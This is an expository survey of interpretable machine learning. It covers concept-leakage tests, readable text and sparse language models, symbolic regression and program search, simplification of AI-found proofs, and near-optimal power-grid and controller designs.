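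A model with hundreds of concepts can be accurate even if the concepts are meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if each image is represented by d numbers, and a weighted sum of them can separate the classes, then a set of random "concepts" will very probably preserve that separation if their number is a large enough multiple of d. As a remedy, the paper arranges the classes in a hierarchy and gives each branching point its own small set of concepts. This multiplies the number of random concepts needed by the number of branching points.

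*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this problem directly by giving each training image the concept labels of another image and retraining the model. The concepts then contained no information about the image, so a model that truly depended on them should have done no better than guessing, which is 10% accuracy with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. A label-free model, which does not need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly because its second stage used continuous concept scores.

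*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept separately:

leakage of a concept = max(0, [I(predicted concept, class) − I(true concept, class)] / H(class))

Here H is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. With a similar measure, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found an average leakage of 0.05 for a basic concept bottleneck model and about 0.10 for two more flexible designs. A fourth design scored almost zero only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score does not prove that a model uses its concepts.

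Training the two stages separately can reduce leakage. Barnett and colleagues trained IAIA-BL's edge classifier without any cancer labels, so training could not optimize the edge scores to carry cancer signals. The second stage still uses raw scores rather than a single edge type, so some leakage is possible. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter design that rounds every concept to yes or no before the second stage. In the two-species example, both wings would then count as black, and the model could again only guess the species. To separate the species without leakage, someone would have to find an attribute that distinguishes them, add it to the list and label it in the training photographs.

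## Text and language models

In text classification, a program assigns a text to one of a few categories, such as star ratings, and a weighted sum of words can do this fairly well. In open-ended generation, a program writes new text, and no model small enough to fit on an index card can compete with large networks. Researchers working on generation have therefore asked whether they can train a large network whose parts people can understand, and how much performance it would lose.

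### Predicting ratings from reviews

Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (*Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, 2025) predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews from their text. They used 10,000 reviews in each of four product categories, with equal numbers of each rating from one to five stars, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. Their readable model was a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which measure how often a word occurs in a review and give less weight to words that occur in many reviews. The main black box was BERT, a pretrained language network that its developers had already adapted to product reviews.

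| Category | Logistic regression on words | Neural network on the same words | BERT | Logistic regression with BERT's rating as an extra input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 48.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Office products | 53.8% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 59.0% |
| Car products | 49.9% | 48.1% | 55.1% | 54.6% |
| Video games | 50.2% | 51.6% | 53.5% | 54.3% |

Logistic regression was two to six points less accurate than BERT. A neural network that used the same word scores as logistic regression was barely more accurate than it, so BERT's lead probably comes from its pretraining and its use of word order. Pretraining gave tabular foundation models a similar advantage. The true gap may be wider, because the reviews had been stripped of punctuation and common words, which could make a network that uses whole sentences less accurate.

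The last column shows that a simple final step does not make a model interpretable. Its regression is easy to follow, but one of the most useful inputs comes from a black box. This combination scores 1.72 on the researchers' scale, where higher numbers mean harder to interpret, while BERT alone scores 1.00. Even the regression on words has a separate weight for every word and rating, so it is closer to Lipton's linear model with thousands of inputs than to a scorecard.

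### Using a language model only during training

Another approach uses a language model to build the features and then discards it. Singh and colleagues introduced an early version, Aug-imodels, in 2023. In the linear form, a language model converts each word or short phrase into a list of numbers, φ(phrase), and training finds one list of weights, w. The score of a text is

score = b + Σ w · φ(phrase)

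Each product w · φ(phrase) is a single number, so a program can calculate it once for every phrase and store the results in a table. A person can then look up how much "arrived broken" lowers a predicted rating without running the language model. TabDistill similarly discards its tabular foundation model. A rare word such as "superb" can also get a sensible weight, because the language model gives it numbers similar to those for "excellent". The linear form adds each phrase's contribution separately, so it can miss a meaning that depends on distant parts of a sentence.

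Concept bottleneck language models, such as the one Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, shorten the list a person has to read. They work like the image versions, but with concepts such as "complains about slow delivery". Concept leakage can inflate their accuracy in the same way.

### Why an index card is too small for generation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code with a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens. Even with this small vocabulary, a table of how often each token follows each other token has 4.2 million entries. The researchers built such a table into their networks because the meaning of every entry is obvious. A table based on the previous two tokens would have 8.6 billion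 entries, and it still could not show whether a quotation mark had been opened ten words earlier.

The rest of each network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons that process the information at each token. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of other components and tends to respond to many unrelated things.

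### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao and colleagues made their transformers weight-sparse by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after every training step and setting the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest networks.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when all the other components were fixed at their average values. A circuit qualified if its loss was 0.15 or less, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

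One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted, before seeing any such failure, that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The full network did make those errors, as did ordinary networks of similar ability, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood part of the network. But they hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work.

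### The price in computing power

The circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same overall loss. Making a network sparser without changing its size shrank the circuits further but raised the loss. Making the network wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, shrank the circuits and lowered the loss. A developer can therefore recover the lost accuracy by building a larger network, although the researchers struggled to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

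Gao and colleagues estimate that the larger, sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary one of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers do not expect sparse networks ever to become as efficient as ordinary ones.

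OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes getting around the problem by either extracting sparse circuits from ordinary networks or finding training methods that need less computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the extra computation and the limit of tens of millions of weights as open problems.

A less drastic constraint may reduce accuracy less. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a network on short children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time but leaving the weights unconstrained. To test whether the neurons had clear meanings, they had a language model describe 100 of them and then use each description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared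 with 61% for an ordinary network with equal loss and 50% for guessing.

That ordinary network had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the readable one needed eight times as many. According to the researchers' formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. This penalty is much smaller than the one for sparse weights. But the network had only five layers, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for large models trained on varied text.

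### Whether the circuits describe the whole network

A circuit that a program has cut out of a network is a simpler model of that network, so it is a kind of post hoc explanation and can be wrong in the same ways as others. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with simple stories and again usually found smaller circuits in sparse networks. He then gave the pruning program the nonsense task of predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The program found a circuit of about 30 components that was right over 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the network to have learned such a rule. The circuit for the ordinary task of matching "he" or "she" to a name had about ten components.

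In another test, the network had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender, and many did. They failed completely when both people had the same gender, but the full network gave the right answer about 81% of the time. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. He also replaced unused components with zeros instead of their averages, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits.

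In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights on ordinary text instead of hand-picked tasks. Their program removed a weight, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text.

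In one of Gao and colleagues' networks, about 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed, meaning they had a short description of when they matter. In a pair of networks with the same design, 9.6% passed in the sparse network and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe, but at least 85% of the remaining weights have no such description. A description of when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does.

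### A language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs, an American company, has applied a looser constraint to a much larger network. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with eight billion weights that can break down every prediction into contributions from concepts. A technical report that followed in June, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how it works. A transformer first processes the text. A concept layer then splits the result into three parts:

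- about 33,000 known concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", which the company defined and labelled in the training text
- about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the network learned without labels
- a residual, which holds whatever the concepts miss

The score of each possible next token is the sum of the contributions from the three parts. For example, when a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, the software can list the concepts that contributed most to each passage of the answer. The breakdown is exact, like that of a GAM, but it covers only the last step, and the transformer that computes which concepts are active is as opaque as any other.

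Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions, on average. That figure includes the discovered concepts, which nobody has named, so the share from named concepts must be lower. The residual matters more than its size suggests, because when the company tried training without one, the model lost enough ability that the company kept it. Removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests, according to the February announcement.

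One critic objected, in a forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, that training a network to display the right concepts might only make it look interpretable, without the concepts affecting its decisions. The design partly answers this objection because the contributions add up to the prediction, so deleting one must change the scores. The objection still applies to the labels, since a concept named "Risk and Danger" may carry other information too. When a language model rated how well the known concepts' labels matched the tokens they promote, the average was only 3.8 out of 5.

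### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs compared Steerling with other groups' models on seven benchmarks. The table gives average scores for five of these models, with the two mathematics tests separated from the rest:

| Model | All seven tests | Five general tests | Two mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 11.7 |
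| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 32.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 43.3 |

Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B comes entirely from mathematics. Guide Labs added mathematical text in the last stage of training, which helped raise the score on one of the two tests from 14% to 44%, so the lead is weak evidence about the concept layer. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling, which may explain much of Llama 3 and OLMo 2's advantage. All five are far weaker than the leading language models of late 2026.

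The company also trained small networks with and without the concept layer on the same data. It concluded that the layer worsens predictions by a small amount that stays fixed as networks grow. The evidence for this is limited. The small networks are a poor guide to large ones, because the concept layer held about 89% of the weights in the smallest networks, compared with 4% in Steerling. The fitted curves even imply that with unlimited computing power, networks with the layer would predict better than networks without it. Guide Labs would need to train a second model of Steerling's size, on the same data but without the concept layer, to measure the effect directly.

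Labelling also took computing power. The company's software assigned concepts to more than a trillion tokens, and the reported computing figure appears to cover only the training that followed.

These experiments also help to estimate how much sparse weights raise the loss. For the ordinary networks, each tenfold increase in computing power lowered the loss by about 13%. If the same rate held for the networks of Gao and colleagues, a sparse network that needed 100 times the computing power to match an ordinary one would have a loss about a third higher when trained with the same computing power. A concept layer carries a much smaller penalty but leaves much more of the network unexplained.

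### Whether the Rashomon argument applies

Some language tasks are noisy, contrary to Rudin's view that language problems contain no noise. For example, two customers can write similar reviews and give different star ratings, and in the study by Atrey and colleagues, wrong predictions were often off by only one star.

The next token is often uncertain too. Guide Labs' curve for ordinary networks levels off at a loss of about 1.86, equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among roughly six equally likely tokens. The estimate is rough, but many sentences have more than one good continuation. Complex networks still dominate language modeling, so a noisy outcome alone does not imply that a simple model will do well.

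The evidence better supports another part of the argument, that many different networks reach about the same loss, including some that are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and ordinary networks did poorly on largely the same tokens. They were about as similar in this respect as two ordinary networks that started from different random weights.

The closeness premise is the difficulty because it requires a simple model near each complex one, in the same class. The readable networks had a higher loss than ordinary networks of the same size and matched them only when larger. Each part of a readable network has few connections, but a network with ten million nonzero weights is far from simple as a whole. No experiment has shown that a readable network lies close to a language model of useful size.

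Researchers could test this by training a sparse copy of a large language model and counting how often the two models' most likely next tokens differ. The premise would gain support if they differed on at most about 1% of tokens even as the models grew, and if people could use the copy to predict the original's mistakes on ordinary text.

In early work, Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example worked less well. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models, suggests that many connections in ordinary networks are useless by-products of training.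 If researchers could identify and remove them, a sparse network might remain. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computations of ordinary language models can be described about as compactly using their neurons as using features that a separate program extracts, so these networks may be less tangled than many researchers had assumed.

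## Symbolic regression and program search

Some methods search directly for text that a person can read. Symbolic regression looks for a short formula that fits a table of data, and program search looks for code that scores well on a task. However, a person who can follow a formula or program step by step may still not know why it works.

### How PySR finds a formula

Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, presented PySR, a free program for symbolic regression. PySR stores each formula as a tree of operations, inputs and constants, and improves its formulas by imitating evolution:

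1. It creates several populations of short random formulas.
2. It picks a few formulas from one population, copies the best of them and changes the copy. A mutation might turn a plus into a times or add a term, while a crossover swaps parts between two good formulas. The new formula replaces the oldest in the population.
3. It simplifies formulas, for example by turning x + x + x into 3x, and adjusts their constants to fit the data.
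4. From time to time, it copies good formulas from one population to another.
5. Throughout, it records the most accurate formula of each length.

A program that changed constants only at random could discard the right form, such as c·x², because its initial value of c was poor. *Uncovering Singularities in Feynman Integrals via Machine Learning* (2025) describes PySR as much more reliable than simple evolutionary programs for this reason.

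The search produces a front, which is a list of formulas in which each one is more accurate than all the shorter ones. The analyst then has to choose. The six planets that Johannes Kepler knew make a small example. Let a be a planet's average distance from the Sun, with Earth's distance as 1, and let T be the time it takes to go round the Sun, in years. With both rounded to two decimal places, three candidates compare as follows:

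| Formula for T | Length | Typical error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.84·a | 3 | 2.1 years | |
| a·√a | 4 | 2.0 days | 11.9 |
| a·√a − 0.0008·a + 0.0039 | 10 | 1.6 days | 0.07 |

Length counts every operation, input and constant. PySR offers three rules for choosing a formula, according to *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025), a physics paper that used the program. One of them uses a score for the improvement over the next shorter formula:

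score = ln(previous mean squared error / new mean squared error) / added length

The second formula has by far the highest score, so the analyst should choose it. It is Kepler's third law, usually written T² = a³. The longest formula is slightly more accurate, but rounding Saturn's distance can by itself shift the planet's predicted period by up to eight days, so the extra terms probably fit the rounding errors.

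### Accuracy on real data

In the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, the symbolic regression program PySR came close to EBMs on numerical outcomes, so a single formula can nearly match a model with dozens of charts. PySR did especially well where linear models fitted badly. It also worked on tables with many columns, which the researchers attribute to its step of selecting the most useful columns before the search.

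SRBench is the main benchmark for symbolic regression. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) presented its second version, which compares 25 methods, each run 30 times on 12 datasets, most of them real data with no known formula. No method did best on every dataset, but most of the top methods fitted constants as a separate step, as PySR does.

*Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (Otte, Franke and Hutter, 2026) describes RASR, a newer method that achieved the best average rank on these 12 tables in October 2026. The researchers trained a neural network on about 62 million artificial tables, each paired with a formula. A second training stage rewarded formulas that fitted held-out data and penalised long ones. Given a new table, the network generates 1,024 candidate formulas, and a standard fitting program adjusts their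 constants. The network is a black box, but the user can discard it and keep the formula.

RASR's most accurate version produced formulas with an average length of 27. Two versions with a heavier penalty on length produced formulas that averaged 18 and 10 but fitted less well. EQL, a competing method that ranked close behind, needed formulas about five times as long.

RASR would have had to reduce its error by an average of 7.4% to match the best method on each table. But the comparison included only other symbolic methods, so the gap to boosted trees or a tabular foundation model could be much larger. Twelve tables are also too few for a precise average, as Otte and colleagues acknowledge.

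### A good fit and the right formula

Scientists often want the formula that generated the data as well as accurate predictions. SRBench therefore includes 12 more datasets based on scientific relationships, most of which have an accepted law. Only one method recovered one of the laws, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and their pulsation period.

Kepler's planets were among these datasets. After the researchers had rescaled the data, the formula that came closest to the law in length and accuracy was

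T = 1.98·tanh(0.66·a − 0.56) + 0.78

It fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00. But tanh is an S-shaped curve that never exceeds 1, so the formula implies that no planet's period can be more than 2.76 standard deviations above the average. Neptune's is about 15 standard deviations above the average, with both figures calculated from Kepler's six planets. Both formulas are readable and fit those six planets, as we would expect from Breiman's Rashomon effect, but only Kepler's works for Neptune.

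Reported success rates therefore depend on what counts as solving a problem. Otte and colleagues count a formula as a solution if its R² on test data exceeds 0.999, even if its form is wrong. By this standard, RASR solved 99.3% of the Strogatz problems, which concern systems that change over time, and Operon, an evolutionary program, solved 86.4%. Adding 10% noise lowered the rates to 65.0% for RASR and 5.0% for Operon. On physics formulas from Richard Feynman's lectures, RASR solved 78.9% without noise and Operon solved 85.2%.

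SRBench has also used a stricter standard, which *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) explains. A formula counts as recovered if its difference from the true formula or its ratio to that formula simplifies to a constant.

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could exactly recover 1,000 secret formulas. PySR recovered 29%, another evolutionary program recovered 5%, and three others, including Operon, recovered essentially none. All ran with default settings, so tuning might have helped. In a separate test on the Feynman formulas, PySR recovered nearly all those with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. Some failures are unavoidable. For example, nobody can tell x² from x² + log x when the data are slightly noisy and the values of x are large.

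Newer systems may do better. *AutoSR* (2026) describes an automated search that recovered the exact relation in three problems where twelve established programs all failed. It took about 9 to 33 minutes on each. The researchers had selected the three problems, and they could not rule out that memorised scientific knowledge had helped.

### Searching for programs with language models

Program search extends this approach from formulas to code. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) replaced random mutations with a language model. A person writes a program with one function left to improve and an automatic test that scores the result. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

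1. It chooses two good versions of the function from its collection.
2. It shows them to a language model and asks for a better one.
3. It runs the new version and scores it.
4. It adds the version to the collection if it works, and uses high scorers more often in later requests.

The search can succeed even if the language model makes many mistakes, because the test filters out bad proposals. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses stronger models and can edit whole files of code instead of one short function. TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues presented in 2026, also trains the language model on its own scored attempts during the search.

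The test usually gives a program the same score each time, so Rudin's argument from noisy outcomes does not apply. The output is readable because the search considers only code, but a file of several hundred lines can be as hard to understand as a large decision tree.

### Readable and understood

A program is readable if a person can follow each step. The person understands it if they can also say why the steps work, which helps them predict where the program will fail or adapt it to a new problem.

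FunSearch produced a rule that people could understand for packing items of different sizes, which arrive one at a time, into as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rule does this only if the item would nearly fill the bin, and otherwise chooses a bin that will still have plenty of space. When the researchers read the code, they saw that the rule works by avoiding small gaps, which usually stay empty. In a test with 5,000 items, the new rule used 0.7% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 4.0% for the standard rule.

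Reading the code also helped the researchers with the pure mathematics problem of how many points a grid can hold with no three on a line. They noticed that a program for a related problem treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three, although the code did not show why this symmetry helps. They then searched only for solutions with that symmetry, and so raised a lower bound on the growth rate of the largest sets from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

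AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that is easy to read but only partly understood. For each machine, let c be the share of its free processing power that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest value of

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

A job that needs 10% of a machine's processing power and 10% of its memory scores −2.2, while one that needs 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. An engineer can see that the last two terms favour machines where c and m are equal, which avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors sit idle. The formula doesn't show why all four terms should have equal weight, or whether the rule would suit another company's jobs.

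Google reported that the rule, a one-line formula, recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. It chose the rule over a neural network trained for the same task because the rule performed better and was easier to interpret and debug. This is a direct comparison between the two kinds of model, but it comes from Google's account of its own system.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is less well understood. The usual way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve wrote an optimisation program that found a way to do it in 48, using complex numbers. Anyone can check the 48 products by expanding them, but the list doesn't explain why 48 are enough. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found an equivalent method that doesn't need complex numbers and is simpler to use, but it doesn't explain why 48 are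 enough either.

### Simplifying what AI has found

By late 2026, AI systems were producing many proofs and algorithms that mathematicians had not sought in readable form, and some of them turned out to have much simpler versions. The clearest case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis stated that every algorithm for it needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs only

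2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

which eventually grows more slowly and so refutes the hypothesis. Two days later, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, already linked to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. They had aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. Their proofs therefore give up some strength, but any bound of this kind refutes the hypothesis.

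A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and write up the proof, though they described the main ideas as their own. By then, the blogger Siggy (2026) had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's parameters that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm would help little in practice. The original paper does not state this number, so even someone who had followed the proof could have missed it.

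A second case is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) solved a decades-old open problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that AI generated all the main ideas. The three verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

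People sometimes simplify a result without gaining much insight. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four colours are too few to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. His proof used a network of 1,581 points, which Jaan Parts later reduced to 509, still far too many for a person to grasp. OpenAI's proof that five colours are also too few used a new argument about colourings whose regions have a well-defined area. When it was announced, Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first assumed that it used a larger network.

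These cases show that the first version an AI finds is often not the simplest. They do not show how often a simpler one exists, because people rarely hear about failed attempts to simplify. Famous problems also attract the experts most able to simplify a proof. The results above were a small part of the total output. OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October 2026, and Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of them.

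One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that nobody could read the paper without AI help. She suspects a more natural proof may exist, but she has not found one.

The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is an even more extreme case. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish.

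Simplified proofs are also weaker evidence about predictive models than they may seem. A theorem is just as true when its proof is shorter, but replacing boosted trees with a short formula may reduce accuracy.

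## Engineering designs found by AI

A simpler circuit or power grid, like a simpler predictive model, may work less well than a complicated one, so the question is how much performance engineers lose by choosing a design they can understand. AI already helps to design commercial hardware. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's chip for running AI models.

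### The argument restated for designs

For designs, the hypothesis class becomes a design space X, which contains every design that meets the requirements. The loss becomes a cost C, such as money, weight or lost power. The Rashomon set is then

R = {x in X : C(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · C\*}

Here C\* is the lowest cost of any design in X, and ε is the tolerance. If the cheapest adequate bridge costs €10 million and ε is 5%, the set contains every adequate bridge costing up to €10.5 million. The claim would be that such a set usually contains a design that engineers understand, meaning they can say what each part does and predict the effect of changing it.

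Rudin's argument from outcome noise does not apply when a deterministic simulator scores the designs. But two other kinds of uncertainty can still make a small difference in score unimportant.

Errors in the simulator or its inputs can blur the ranking of designs. Suppose that two plans for a power grid share €85 billion of turbines and cables. Plan A adds €15 billion of batteries and plan B adds €16 billion of hydrogen storage, so A is cheaper by €1 billion. If batteries turn out to cost 10% more than expected, B is cheaper by €0.5 billion. If turbines cost 10% more, both plans rise by the same amount and A is still cheaper. Errors therefore affect the ranking only through the parts that differ. One plan would still in fact cost less than the other, because errors in the estimates, like clerical errors in court records, don't change the real gap.

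The other is variation in manufacturing. Suppose that one filter design loses 1.0 decibels of signal on average and another loses 1.1, and that copies of each vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. A random copy of the worse design then beats a random copy of the better one about 36% of the time. Someone who buys one phone would hardly notice the difference, but a company that makes ten million phones with the better design still gets a lower average loss.

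According to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, microwave devices that software had shaped to meet a target kept performing well under small manufacturing variations. Complicated designs may therefore not depend on exact dimensions more than simple ones do, so manufacturing variation may not favour simple designs.

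Either kind of uncertainty can justify a wider tolerance, as can a customer who only needs a part that meets a specification. A wider tolerance admits more designs, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is understandable.

### Near-optimal power grids

Energy planners have computed sets like R since at least 2011, under the name "modelling to generate alternatives". Neumann and Brown (2019) applied the method to Europe in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*. Their model divides the continent into 100 regions and balances supply and demand every two hours for a year. A program first finds the cheapest combination of wind, solar, storage and power lines. The researchers then cap the cost at, for example, 4% above that minimum, and the program finds the smallest and largest amounts of one technology that can be built under the cap.

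The cheapest fully renewable system costs €246 billion a year. Accepting an increase of only 0.5%, or €1.2 billion, lets planners vary onshore wind by roughly 200 gigawatts in either direction and offshore wind by roughly 150. Larger increases let them omit a technology altogether:

| Technology left out | Share of electricity in the cheapest plan | Cost increase that allows it | Extra cost per year |
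|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 24% | 4% | €10 billion |
| Offshore wind | 55% | 7.5% | €18 billion |
| Solar panels | 16% | 10% | €25 billion |
| All wind | 79% | More than 10% | More than €25 billion |

The researchers tested eight cost limits between 0.5% and 10%, so the exact thresholds may be a little lower. In the cheapest plan, solar supplies the least electricity of the three technologies, but it costs the most to omit. One optimal plan is therefore a poor guide to which parts can be replaced, just as Breiman warned against judging which inputs matter from one well-fitting regression.

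This set is easier to explore than a Rashomon set of decision trees because it is convex, which means any mixture of two plans in the set is also in the set. If a plan without onshore wind costs 4% more than the cheapest plan, a plan halfway between them has half the cheapest plan's onshore wind and costs at most 2% more. Two decision trees with different splits have no comparable halfway point.

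Convexity also lets the program prove that some plans are impossible within a given cost limit. Every fully renewable plan in the model whose cost is within 10% of the lowest needs more than 500 gigawatts of wind power, about two thirds of the amount in the cheapest plan, as well as some hydrogen storage and some new transmission lines. Planners can't combine the savings in the table freely, since they can drop onshore or offshore wind but not both.

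These results assume fixed prices. Neumann and Brown (2021), in *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems*, solved more than 50,000 planning problems with varying prices. The yearly cost of batteries, for example, ranged from €30 to €125 per kilowatt. Many different systems remained close to the lowest cost across this range of prices, but some grid expansion, long-term storage and a good deal of wind power still appeared essential.

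Varying the prices alone would not have revealed this range. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) explains that a plan that is optimal under one set of prices may be far from optimal under another. Collecting the best plan for each set of prices therefore does not produce the Rashomon set for any of them.

The energy studies are good evidence that a real design problem can have a large and varied Rashomon set without any outcome noise. They are weaker evidence that the set contains simpler designs, because the researchers looked for plans that use different technologies, not plans that are easier to understand. Leaving out a technology shortens the list of parts but may make the rest of the plan more intricate. When the program minimised new power lines, the resulting plan relied instead on more storage and on generation spread over more regions.

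Analysts have also tried to make the whole set of near-optimal plans understandable. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) describes these plans as a polyhedron (a many-sided solid) and samples from it. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses the same approach for importing fuels made with electricity, with a tolerance of 10%, and then applies interpretable machine learning to sort the designs into a few types. The planner still has to choose a design, because the interpretable model only describes the options.

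### Controllers that fit on a page

A controller repeatedly reads measurements and chooses an action, such as turning a heat pump up or down. Its rule for choosing is called a policy. Reinforcement learning improves a policy, usually a neural network, by trial and error to earn a high total reward. A decision tree or a short program can also serve as a policy, so researchers can compare its reward directly with a neural network's.

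VIPER, an early method that Osbert Bastani and colleagues presented in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A tree trained only on the network's past actions can fail because small errors add up. If it matches the network on 99% of steps and the mismatches are independent, it has only a 13% chance of matching on all of 200 steps. One wrong action can also lead to a situation that the network never encountered, so the tree was not trained to handle it. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and trains a new tree on those actions. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm.

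Other methods optimise the reward that the tree itself earns. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that starts with a "soft" tree, in which each question leads to a blend of both branches instead of just one, so that training can adjust the tree gradually. A program then converts it into an ordinary tree. In tests that included balancing a pole on a moving cart, such trees performed well compared with a neural network, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret.

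Conversion to an ordinary tree can reduce performance. SYMPOL, a 2025 method, avoids this by training the ordinary tree directly. *Information Templates* (2025) compares both approaches with a new tree policy that decides which measurements to take before making a prediction. The new policy earned the highest reward at similar numbers of leaves. As with CART and exact search, a small tree may perform poorly because of its training method rather than its size limit.

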